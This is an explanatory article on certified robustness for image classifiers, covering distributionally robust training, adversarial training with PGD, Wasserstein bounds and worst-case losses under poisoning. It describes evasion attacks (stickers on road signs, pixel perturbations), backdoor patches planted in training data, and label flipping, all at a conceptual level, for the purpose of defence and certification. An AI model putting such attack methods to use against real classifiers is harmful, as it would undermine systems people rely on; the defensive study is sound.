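# Distributionally robust losses that certify a classifier against evasion, poisoning and overfitting

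## Two attacks, finite samples and what a certificate promises

Ordinary training minimises a machine-learning model's average loss on the training examples. Training with a distributionally robust loss minimises the worst average loss over a set of probability distributions near those examples. If the designer chooses the set well, the minimised value is also, with high probability, an upper bound on the model's loss on new data that an attacker has tampered with. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) proposed the holistic robust (HR) loss for neural networks. This loss accounts for tampering before training, tampering after training, and sampling error in a small sample.

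### Training loss, test loss and the gap

A classifier assigns an input x, say a photograph, to one of K classes. A neural network does this by turning the pixels into K probabilities that add up to one; the class with the largest probability is its answer. What it computes depends on its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, which together go by the symbol θ. An example z = (x, y) pairs an input with its label y, and a loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the network does on that example. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

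ℓ(θ, (x, y)) = −log (the probability that the network gives to class y)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, so a confident mistake has a much higher loss than an uncertain one.

Empirical risk minimisation, the standard method, picks the θ with the lowest training loss, which is the average loss over the n training examples. The goal is a low test loss, which is the average loss over new examples.

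On average, the training loss is lower than the test loss, and Bennouna and colleagues give a short argument for this. Suppose two networks are trained on independent samples of the same size from the same source, and both are then scored on the first sample. If training finds the true minimum, the first network has the lowest loss any network can have on that sample, so the second cannot do better. But the second network has not seen that sample, so its expected loss there is the expected test loss, which must therefore be at least the expected training loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that machine learning researchers call this effect overfitting, while decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse and portfolio theorists call it error maximisation.

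The gap comes from statistical error, the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from, which arises even without an attacker. A sample from a balanced source may by chance contain many more cats than dogs, and a network that minimises the training loss will then favour cats at the expense of dogs. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, call this perhaps the mildest cause of overfitting, because it shrinks as data accumulate. For a classifier fixed before the sample is seen, the typical difference between its average loss on the sample and its true average loss is the standard deviation of the loss divided by √n. If the standard deviation is 1, that is 0.1 with a hundred examples and 0.01 with ten thousand. The error is harder to bound for a trained classifier, because its parameters were chosen to make the average loss on this particular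 sample low. More data doesn't reduce the share of false labels if the attacker keeps pace, so a tenth of the labels can be false at n = 1,000,000 just as at n = 1,000.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker can change the inputs to a trained classifier, within some limit, but cannot change its parameters or training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a case in which researchers defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

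Proving anything about such attacks requires a formal statement of the limit. Let N be the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may add to an example. In most of the literature N is a ball of radius ε, which means the attacker may move the pixels by a distance of at most ε but may not change the label. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Bennouna and colleagues set ε to 8/255 and measured distance by the largest change to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, every pixel value may then shift by up to eight, which a person would hardly notice.

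The stickers fall outside that ball, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount and leaves the rest alone. A designer who wants to defend against stickers needs a differently shaped N, and a bound for one N need not hold for another. This matters in practice. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages that found 100 evasive samples among 4,600 the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing an optimal perturbation.

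A poisoning attack comes earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples. It is measured by how many examples are false rather than how far each one moves. Up to a share α of the n examples may be false, and a false example may be anything. In a well-known image attack from 2017, the attacker added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained network then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. This attack, called a "backdoor", requires access to both training and test data, because somebody has to put the patch on the test image as well. In the notation here, α must cover the altered training pictures and N must contain the patch. In other poisoning attacks, the attacker changes only labels (label flipping) or only inputs (clean-label poisoning).

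Tampering with a small share of the data can do a great deal of harm. Bennouna and colleagues cite a 2008 attack on spam filters that needed to tamper with only 1% of the data. Accounts of the attack differ, but α is small in either case. Bennouna and colleagues describe it as a change of labels, while Vassilev and colleagues say it inserted spam messages full of words from legitimate mail, which taught the filter to block legitimate mail too.

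Random label noise and deliberate attacks both count toward the same allowance α, but they affect a classifier differently. Labelling mistakes scattered evenly over the classes partly cancel out, while an attacker can use the same number of false labels entirely to make stop signs look like speed-limit signs. A bound that holds for the worst possible α share therefore also holds for a random α share, but a bound for a random share may not hold for the worst one. In their poisoning tests on CIFAR-10, Bennouna and colleagues picked up to 25% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. Good results in these tests are much weaker evidence of robustness to an adversary than of robustness to careless labelling.

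### The order of events

Putting the pieces in sequence, following the set-up of Bennouna and colleagues:

1. There is a clean distribution D over examples, which nobody observes directly.
2. The trainer collects n independent examples from D.
3. The poisoner falsifies up to αn of them. The trainer sees only the result, and D_n stands for the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each example in it.
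4. Training picks θ from D_n.
5. New examples arrive from D, and the evader moves each of them by some δ in N. Their distribution after this step is D_test, the attacked test distribution.

The goal is to control the attacked test loss, L_test(θ), which is the average of ℓ(θ, z) when z comes from D_test. The trainer has D_n, which differs from D_test because of false data, sampling error and perturbations. The evader moves last and may know θ in full, so D_test can depend on the trained network. The scheme uses the same D in steps 2 and 5, so it makes no separate allowance for changes in the world between training and use, such as a new camera or a new season.

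| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of training examples |
| N | Set of perturbations that the evader may add to a test example |
| ε | Radius of N, when N is a ball |
| α | Largest share of the training examples that the poisoner may falsify; at α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, a thousand examples |
| r | Allowance for statistical error, zero or more; a larger r makes room for a less representative sample |

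### An upper bound from a set of distributions

Since the trainer cannot identify D_test, the next best thing is to name a set of distributions that very probably contains it. This is an ambiguity set, U for short. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) then chooses θ to minimise the worst expected loss over that set:

minimise over θ: max { average of ℓ(θ, z) under D′ : D′ in U }

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should buy when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. For classifiers, U is usually a neighbourhood of D_n, containing all distributions within some radius under some measure of how far apart two distributions are. At radius zero, U contains only D_n and the problem reduces to ordinary training. Adversarial training, which minimises the average loss under the worst perturbation of each training example,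 is also DRO, but its U does not account for poisoning or sampling error.

The reason for all this machinery fits on two lines. If D_test belongs to U, then for every θ

L_test(θ) = average loss under D_test
 ≤ max { average loss under D′ : D′ in U } = robust training loss.

The proof uses only the fact that the maximum over a set is at least the value at any member of it. The difficult part is showing that the relevant distribution belongs to the set.

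As a toy example, suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on every daytime photograph and 1.0 on every night-time one, and that 20% of the training sample is night-time. The training loss is 0.28. Let U contain every mixture with between 10% and 30% night-time pictures. The worst mixture in U has 30%, so the robust loss is 0.37. If the true share is 27%, the test loss is 0.34 and the bound holds. If it is 40%, the test loss is 0.46, which exceeds the bound because the true mixture is outside U.

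Two details of the argument matter later. The argument has to hold for every θ at once, and it does. Training chooses θ after looking at the data, so a bound for one network fixed in advance would not cover the network it chooses. For the same reason, U has to contain every distribution that a permitted evader could produce against any network.

The other detail is probability. U sits around D_n, D_n depends on a random sample, and an unlucky sample may leave D_test outside. Kuhn and colleagues write the resulting guarantee as an inequality for data without an attacker; with the attacked test loss in place of the ordinary one, it reads

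Pr( L_test(θ) ≤ certified loss ) ≥ 1 − η,

where θ is the network that training returned and η is a small failure probability such as 0.05. The probability refers to the draw of the training sample. It does not mean that 95% of test images are safe; it means that if the trainer could repeat the whole exercise with fresh samples, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, an influential paper on the method from 2015, accordingly treats the optimal value of the robust problem as an upper confidence bound on the cost out of sample.

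Such a bound is easy to get, but it can be useless. Bennouna and Van Parys point out that a formula which always predicts an infinite loss satisfies the guarantee. A finite bound can also be too high to be useful. With ten classes, a network that ignores its input and gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.30 on every example, however the input is perturbed, so a certified loss above 2.30 is worse than that network's. An oversized set also harms the network, because it is then trained for distributions that will never occur. Bennouna and colleagues found that performance fell when they set α too high. The aim is therefore a tight bound, the smallest one that still holds with the stated probability.

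### Three claims that sound alike

The guarantee above is a population certificate, meaning a high-probability upper bound on the average loss over the attacked test distribution. It can also limit the error rate. When a network picks the wrong class, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that example is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. A certified cross-entropy of 0.2 therefore caps the attacked error rate at about 29%, while a certified loss above 0.69 gives no cap.

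Surviving a known attack is a much weaker claim than having a certificate. Testers commonly run projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative search for a damaging perturbation within N, and report the classifier's accuracy on the perturbed inputs. If the search finds a perturbation that raises the loss on an image to 3, the worst-case loss is at least 3, but it may be higher because the search may have missed a more damaging perturbation. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a certificate gives an upper bound. Past failures show how wide the gap between them can be. Vassilev and colleagues recount that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another group later broke thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each.

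A per-prediction certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular prediction. For evasion, randomised smoothing gets such proofs by taking the most likely answer under random noise, and formal verification gets them by analysing the network's arithmetic. For poisoning, Deep Partition Aggregation trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data, which reduces the influence of any false example on their joint answer.

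Neither kind of certificate replaces the other. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to fail on a single face and behave well otherwise. If that face makes up one test image in 10,000 and its loss is 10, it adds 0.001 to the average loss, so a population certificate can be valid and tight even when the attack succeeds. A per-prediction certificate for that image, with a large enough limit, would rule the attack out, but somebody has to compute it for that image, and the computation may fail. Randomised smoothing, for example, typically certifies only some test inputs.

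## Evasion: training on the worst perturbation

An evader who knows a network can choose, for each example, the permitted change that raises the loss most. The perturbed loss is the loss after that change:

ℓ^N(θ, z) = max { ℓ(θ, z + δ) : δ in N }

Adversarial training looks for the θ with the lowest average perturbed loss on the training set:

minimise over θ: L_AT(θ) = average of ℓ^N(θ, z) under D_n

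Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, which alternates between two problems. The inner problem is to find the worst δ for each training image with θ fixed, as an attacker would. The outer problem is to change θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, which are held fixed.

### How PGD searches for the worst perturbation

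For a deep network there is no formula for the worst δ, because the loss rises and falls many times as the pixels change. Mądry and colleagues search for it with PGD, which starts at a random point in the permitted ball around the image and repeats one step:

new image = Π( current image + a × sign of the gradient )

The sign of the gradient at each pixel value shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Because the step uses only the sign, every value moves by the same amount, the step size a. The projection Π then moves any value outside the ball to the nearest permitted value.

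In the CIFAR-10 runs, ε was 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, the step size was 2 and each search took seven steps. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original image, so it can range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 105. If the gradient for that pixel is positive, the first step takes it to 107. The second takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then becomes negative because the other pixels have changed, the third step takes it down to 106. After the seventh step, the trainer computes the loss on the perturbed image and makes one ordinary update of θ. Each image therefore needs about eight gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one.

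The update relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising perturbation. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximiser. Most networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so their loss has kinks. PGD also finds only an approximate maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems but report that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

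It is harder to establish how close PGD comes to the true maximum. Madry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But random restarts can all reach similar losses and still miss a narrow peak. In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) chose the starting points by bounding the gradient over whole regions, and report up to 40% more successful attacks on adversarially trained networks.

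The method made networks much harder to attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network with 99.2% clean accuracy fell to 6.4% under a single gradient step of full size. The adversarially trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy and kept 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% when the same attack ran for twenty.

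Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, even though they classified images accurately after ordinary training.

### The ambiguity set behind adversarial training

To write adversarial training as DRO, Bennouna and colleagues use an unusual distance between distributions. A transport plan describes how to turn D_n into another distribution D′ by moving probability mass, and it costs nothing to move mass by a perturbation in N. Any other move costs 1 per unit of mass, however far the mass goes:

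LP_N(D_n, D′) = the least share of mass, over all transport plans, that moves outside N

Suppose four training examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and N allows moves of up to 0.1. Let D′ put a quarter of its mass at each of 0.05, 1.1, 1.95 and 7. The first three points are within reach of their originals and the fourth isn't, so the distance is 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if the fourth point were at 3.2.

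Now set the distance to zero. The ambiguity set

U_N(D_n) = { D′ : LP_N(D_n, D′) = 0 }

holds every distribution that an attacker can reach by moving each training example within N, including those that split an example's weight between several positions. The worst expected loss over this set is L_AT(θ), for two reasons. All the mass in D′ lies within N of the example it came from, so its loss is at most the perturbed loss of that example. And moving each example to its own worst position gives a member of the set whose average loss is exactly L_AT(θ).

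The two-line proof of a certificate requires D_test to belong to U_N(D_n), which it almost never does. The evader perturbs new examples from D, and a new photograph hardly ever lies within eight levels per pixel of a training photograph. A trainer who knew D could build the set around D, and it would then contain D_test. With only a sample, L_AT(θ) is not an upper bound on the attacked test loss, and the gap between them grows in long training runs, an effect called robust overfitting.

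### A budget for the average movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the average movement instead of the movement of each example. Their cost of moving an example is the squared Euclidean distance between the old and the new input, and it is infinite if the label changes. The Wasserstein distance W(P, D) is the lowest average cost of any transport plan from D to P. (The square is their convention; other authors average the plain distance.) The robust objective is

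minimise over θ: max { average of ℓ(θ, z) under P : W(P, D) ≤ ρ }

where ρ is the attacker's budget. With ρ = 0.01, the attacker may move every image by 0.1, or may move one image in a hundred by 1 and leave the others alone.

An evader who moves each test image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε produces a D_test with W(D_test, D) ≤ ε². A bound for the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ = ε² therefore covers this evader. It also covers attackers who move some images farther than ε, as long as the average squared distance is at most ε². Including these attackers makes the worst-case loss higher. Covering the usual image attacks also requires a large ρ. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so ρ must be about 3.

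Maximising over all distributions in the ball looks hopeless, but a duality result turns it into a separate problem for each example. Let γ be a price per unit of squared distance, and define the penalised surrogate

φ_γ(θ, z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(θ, z) − γ × cost of moving z₀ to z }

Then, for the ball around the training sample,

max { average of ℓ under P : W(P, D_n) ≤ ρ } = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + average of φ_γ under D_n }

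One half of the proof is short. Any P in the ball has a plan with average cost at most ρ. The average loss under P is the average of (loss − γ × cost) plus γ times the average cost. The first term is at most the average of φ_γ, and the second is at most γρ. Proving the other half, that some γ makes the two sides equal, takes more theory.

If the loss is linear with slope 2, for instance, an attacker who moves an example by a distance d raises the loss by 2d and incurs a penalty of γd². The net gain is largest at d = 1/γ, where it is also 1/γ. For ρ = 0.01, the right-hand side of the formula is therefore the clean loss plus 0.01γ + 1/γ. The added terms are smallest at γ = 10, where they total 0.2 and the attacker moves every example by 0.1.

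### Why a high price makes the problem easy

Sinha and colleagues fix γ rather than ρ and minimise the average of φ_γ, because a large enough γ makes the inner maximisation easy. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input. Its curvature in any direction is then at most L. The penalty γ × distance² subtracts a curvature of 2γ everywhere. If γ exceeds L/2, the difference curves downwards in every direction (it is strongly concave), so it has a single peak and gradient ascent reaches it quickly. The paper states the condition as γ ≥ L, for a cost scaled to have a curvature of at least 1.

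Training then resembles adversarial training without the projection. The trainer draws an example, uses gradient ascent from the original input to maximise the penalised loss, and updates θ at the point reached. In the experiments, each ascent took 15 steps, and training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. Here Danskin's theorem holds as stated, because the loss is smooth and the maximiser is unique. For smooth losses, Sinha and colleagues prove that the method converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, up to a fixed error from stopping each ascent early.

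The argument fails for ReLU networks because their kinks leave them with no finite L. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such a network is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They replace ReLUs with exponential linear units (ELUs), which have no kinks.

### The certificate

Let the attacker's ball now surround the true distribution D. For a loss with a fixed maximum, Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the sample,

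max { average of ℓ under P : W(P, D) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ under D_n + e_n(t)

for all θ, ρ and γ at once. At t = 3 the failure probability is about 5%. If ρ ≥ ε², the left side is at least the attacked test loss. This is a population certificate for evasion, which adversarial training does not supply. It assumes that the training sample is genuine.

For a given network and penalty, let ρ̂ be the average squared distance from each training example to its peak. At radius ρ = ρ̂, the first two terms add up to the exact worst-case loss over the ball around D_n.

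The third term, e_n(t), covers sampling error and is the bound's weak point. It grows with the complexity of the model, roughly as √(d/n) for d parameters and n training examples. With a million parameters and 50,000 images, that factor is about 4.5, and it is multiplied by constants that depend on the loss, so the bound may well exceed 2.30, the loss of a network that ignores its input. Sinha and colleagues say that the bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave e_n(t) out when they plot the certificate. Training cannot reduce this term because it is the same for every θ. Bennouna and colleagues also object that Wasserstein training overfits much as adversarial training does.

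A second version avoids the problem by guaranteeing a bound only for the images in a test set, not for the whole population. The duality result holds for any distribution, including the one that puts equal weight on each test image. So γρ plus the average of φ_γ over the test images bounds the average loss that any attack within the budget can cause on those images, with no term for sampling error.

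### What the experiments found

The first experiment used points in the plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, with a gap between the classes. Sinha and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units, using γ = 2. About 70% of the points were in the inner class, so a robust boundary should sit further out than an ordinary one. It did, and it was nearly symmetric with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs.

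The MNIST experiment compared the penalised method with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training, using a convolutional network with ELUs. The penalty γ was about 0.37, and the adversarial methods were matched to the same average movement. Every method kept at least 99% clean accuracy. Under PGD attacks, all the robust methods beat ordinary training, and the penalised method did best. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak and understate φ_γ, so even this run had no complete proof. When γ was halved, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images and the differences between the methods became less clear. Against large attacks, the penalised method did worse than adversarial training with a per-pixel limit.

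The third experiment was a control task in which an agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, for at most 400 time steps, while an adversary perturbed the state that followed each action. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. With a pole of twice the mass, an ordinary agent, trained without any perturbation, lasted 150.1 steps and the robust one lasted 334.0. With a pole of half the length, the ordinary agent lasted 245.2 steps and the robust one 400.0. With five times the gravity, they lasted 189.8 and 398.5 steps. The gains are large, but the experiment compared the robust agent with no other baseline.

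### Small perturbations, smooth networks and a price for a radius

Wang and colleagues say the method's bound is useful only for very small regions, such as a Euclidean distance of 0.1, and that training becomes ineffective when every pixel may change by 0.1. The second region is much larger, because changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.1 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 2.8. Wang and colleagues also say the method cannot support ReLU networks. This is slightly overstated, since Sinha and colleagues did train one, but without a guarantee.

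Sinha and colleagues accept most of this. They promise "small to moderate" robustness and call their method a heuristic for attacks with large budgets.

Another difficulty with fixing the penalty instead of the radius is that the radius depends on the network and is known only after training. In *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) used the same penalty of 1.5 for two network designs on CIFAR-10, and the corresponding radii were 0.92 and 0.57. Someone who must defend against a given ε has to search for the penalty that produces it, and that penalty may be too low for concavity.

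### Smoothing the classifier with noise

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the restriction on activations. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, in both training and use, and average the loss over the noise, which smooths out kinks in the loss. If the original loss lies between 0 and M, the gradient of the averaged loss changes by at most 2M/σ² per unit of distance, whatever the activations. A large enough penalty on the perturbation then makes the inner problem concave for ReLU networks too.

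With σ = 0.1 and a loss capped at 1, the formula gives L = 200, so the penalty must exceed 100 to guarantee concavity. Yang and colleagues trained with penalties between 0.25 and 5, which are too small for the bound to guarantee concavity, though the true curvature may be far below the bound.

They also prove that the worst-case loss with noise is no higher than the worst-case loss without it. This is less of an advantage than it sounds, because the proof counts the noise against the attacker's budget. The noisy case therefore allows fewer distributions, so its maximum cannot be higher.

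On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack at a Euclidean radius of 0.92, their network scored 66.9%, compared with 50.4% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trades clean accuracy against stability under perturbation. They also report beating the method of Sinha and colleagues at every perturbation penalty they tried, using ELU networks throughout. But in the same comparison a network trained with PGD scored 0.88%, which is implausibly low against the attack it was trained on and suggests that something went wrong with that baseline. Random noise can also mislead an attacker who relies on gradients, so a 20-step attack may overstate the noisy network's robustness.

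### Where the method stands

The penalty on perturbing the images is still the obstacle in 2026. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, a preprint from September, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue that a penalty high enough to guarantee concavity keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that the robust loss is almost the ordinary loss. It is also hard to find out how high that penalty is. Even the simpler constant that limits how fast a network's output changes is NP-hard to compute, and loose upper bounds for AlexNet, an image network from 2012, reach about a million. The useful penalties are much lower, and at those values the inner problem has many peaks.

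They propose two better ways to search for the worst perturbations. An optimal attacker never perturbs two examples in a way that swapping their destinations would reduce the total perturbation, since the swap would leave the same set of perturbed inputs. Running gradient ascent separately from each example can break this rule. The first method tries, for each image in a batch, the points reached from the other images, keeps the best one and resumes gradient ascent from there. The second trains another network to produce all the perturbations, with a design that enforces the rule. They tested both methods on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, using AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

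| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | not given |
| Adversarial, after Mądry and colleagues | 90.1% | 50.3% | 659 s |
| Penalised, after Sinha and colleagues | 90.1% | 48.9% | 1,320 s |
| Penalised, with shared destinations | 91.4% | 54.5% | 3,612 s |
| Penalised, with a second network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 4,037 s |

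In this comparison, the original penalised method was slightly worse than plain adversarial training and took twice as long. The new versions beat adversarial training by four to seven points but took five to six times as long to train. These results, all against known attacks, come from a single recent preprint. At these values of γ, a search may miss the true maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on φ_γ and cannot certify anything. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that sharing destinations comes close to the true maximum as the batch grows, but images with thousands of pixel values would probably need impractically large batches.

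Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that ranking classifiers by worst-case cross-entropy can reverse their ranking by worst-case accuracy. This problem would remain even if trainers could solve the inner maximisation exactly. Suppose there are ten classes, and one network gives the right class a probability of 0.11 on every image, however an attacker perturbs it, and splits the rest evenly. This network is always right, but its loss is 2.21. A second network that always gives the right class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51 has a loss of only 0.71, so a trainer who minimises the worst-case loss would prefer it even though it is always wrong. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that their attacks ranked in opposite orders under the two measures.

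The result matters most when the certified loss is above 0.69 and therefore doesn't limit the error rate. A smaller certified loss is then not evidence that the classifier is more accurate.

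## Poisoning: allowing a share of the training data to be false

Adversarial training and related Wasserstein methods assume the training examples are genuine. Suppose instead that a poisoner has falsified up to a share α of them, and that nobody perturbs the test inputs. The trainer can't tell which examples are false, but the limit on their number still restricts what the clean sample could have been.

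### How far poisoning can move a sample

Let C_n be the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each of the n examples before the poisoner touches them. The trainer sees D_n, in which up to αn of those examples are false. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the least share of probability mass that must change to turn one into the other. Putting the original examples back turns D_n into C_n and changes at most a share α of the mass, so

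TV(D_n, C_n) ≤ α

The inequality holds even if the poisoner studies the whole sample before choosing what to falsify. Bennouna and Van Parys point out that this distance is a special case of LP_N, the distance underlying adversarial training, in which N contains only the zero perturbation.

The natural ambiguity set is therefore the ball of all distributions within total variation distance α of D_n. It contains C_n, so the worst expected loss over the ball bounds the network's average loss on the clean sample from above. It doesn't bound the test loss, because C_n is a finite sample from D. If the inputs vary continuously, D gives probability zero to any n particular points, so it lies at distance 1 from every sample and outside the ball. The allowance r for statistical error has to account for the difference between C_n and D.

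### The worst loss within that distance

Let M be the highest loss that the network has on any possible example, in the sample or not. To make the average loss as high as possible, take mass α away from the examples with the lowest losses and put it all where the loss is M:

worst loss = average loss under D_n + α × ( M − average loss of the lowest share α )

Ten examples with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.0 have an average loss of 0.40. With M = 5 and α = 0.1, raising one example's loss from 0.1 to 5 adds 0.49 to the average, so the worst-case average loss is 0.89. When αn is not a whole number, the borderline example keeps part of its weight.

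No distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss than the formula gives. Any D′ in the ball shares at least 1 − α of its mass with D_n. The remaining mass can lie anywhere, but its loss is at most M, and the shared mass contributes most when it sits on the examples with the highest losses. The formula gives the expected loss when both contributions are at their maximum.

Bennouna and Van Parys write the result in terms of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR_s is the average loss over the worst share s of cases, so

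worst loss = (1 − α) × CVaR_(1−α) + αM

In the example, CVaR_0.9 is the average of the nine highest losses, 0.433, and 0.9 × 0.433 + 0.1 × 5 is again 0.89. (Authors disagree about the subscript, and Bennouna and Van Parys label the same quantity by the share left out.)

They also prove that no smaller formula is valid against every poisoner within the limit. Any distribution in the ball could be the clean one, so a formula that gave a value below the loss on the worst distribution would fail if that distribution were the clean one.

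### What the bound is worth

For error rates, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. M is then 1 and the lowest losses are 0, so the bound is the observed training error plus α. At α = 0.1, a network that misclassifies 3% of its training examples misclassifies at most 13% of the clean sample.

Cross-entropy gives a much weaker result, because M grows with the network's confidence. Suppose there are ten classes, a false example may have any label, and a network gives the right class a probability of p on every image and splits the rest evenly. Its loss is −log p on the training examples, but M is −log((1 − p)/9), the loss when the label is wrong. At α = 0.1, the worst loss is smallest when p = 0.9, where these two losses are 0.105 and 4.50 and the worst loss is 0.54. No network can get below that, even on clean data. Since a misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69,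 a certified loss of 0.54 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 79%. At α = 0.2, the lowest possible worst loss is 0.94, which is above 0.69 and so gives no useful bound on the error rate.

A trainer can avoid most of this by minimising the cross-entropy version, which has useful gradients, and then computing the bound for the error rate. The argument holds for every θ at once, so the certificate and the training can use different losses. The compromise at p = 0.9 also shows that, during training, the term αM penalises a network for predictions so confident that a single false label would cause a large loss.

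### Why the highest losses stay in

Poisoned examples often have high losses, since a false label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. Methods from classical robust statistics, which goes back to John Tukey and Peter Huber, therefore reduce the influence of the examples that fit worst. Trimming, the simplest of these methods, drops the share α of examples with the highest losses. The worst-case loss instead drops the share with the lowest losses, which seems counterproductive.

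Trimming is meant to recover the model that clean data would have produced, which requires a good guess about which examples are false. The worst-case loss requires no such guess, but it has to be an upper bound whichever examples are false, including in the most damaging case, where they are the ones the network fits best. If the poisoner replaced hard examples with easy ones, the observed average loss is too low, and the bound has to correct for that.

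With two classes, the loss of 2.0 in the list above means that the network gave the recorded class a probability of 0.135. If the label was flipped, the true class has a probability of 0.865 and a loss of 0.145, so the clean average is 0.21. If the example is rare but genuine, and none of the data is poisoned, the clean average is 0.40.

| | Label was flipped | Example is rare but genuine |
|---|---|---|
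| Average loss on the clean sample | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary average | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average after trimming the highest loss | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Trimming estimates the loss almost exactly for the flipped label but underestimates it by nearly half for the genuine example. In both cases, the worst-case loss is a valid bound but a poor estimate.

The effects on training differ in the same way. Under the worst-case loss, a flipped label keeps its full weight of 1/n and continues to pull the network towards the wrong answer, while trimming removes the pull. A rare genuine example also keeps its weight under the worst-case loss, but trimming may never give it any. Because the network does not learn from the example, its loss stays high and the next round of trimming removes it again. This is a serious failure if the example is the only photograph of a stop sign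 in snow.

A skilled poisoner can also exploit trimming. Networks easily learn a backdoor patch, after which the patched pictures have low losses, so trimming by loss keeps them and discards difficult genuine pictures. The worst-case loss does not remove the backdoor either, but it does stop the patched pictures' low losses from reducing the overall loss. Partition-and-vote defences such as Deep Partition Aggregation limit these attacks differently.

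A trainer can combine the two by training with trimming and then computing the worst-case loss of the resulting network on the untrimmed sample. Because the bound holds for every θ, the certificate is as valid as for any other network, although the network was not trained to make the bound small.

### A Wasserstein ball around poisoned data

Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, also takes the pessimistic side but measures distance differently. Each training record comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − α and from a poison distribution Q otherwise. The Wasserstein distance W, here the plain average distance without squaring, between this mixture and D is at most α × W(Q, D), because only the poisoned share has to move. With high probability, D therefore lies within

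ρ = ζ + α × W(Q, D)

of the observed sample, where ζ allows for statistical error. If λ(θ) is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the example (its Lipschitz constant), moving mass by an average distance of ρ raises the average loss by at most ρλ(θ). The trainer minimises

average loss under D_n + ρ × λ(θ)

which is an upper bound on the clean loss. For logistic regression, λ(θ) is at most a constant times the size of the parameter vector, so the method becomes ordinary regularisation, the familiar penalty on large parameters. This explains why such penalties had helped earlier classifiers against false labels.

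Unlike the total variation ball, this one covers D itself as well as the clean sample. However, the allowance ζ shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/p) in p dimensions. Farokhi's wine data have 11 inputs and one output, so p = 12 and halving ζ takes 4,096 times as many records. The other term, W(Q, D), is even harder to determine because it depends on where the poisoner puts the false records, which the trainer doesn't know.

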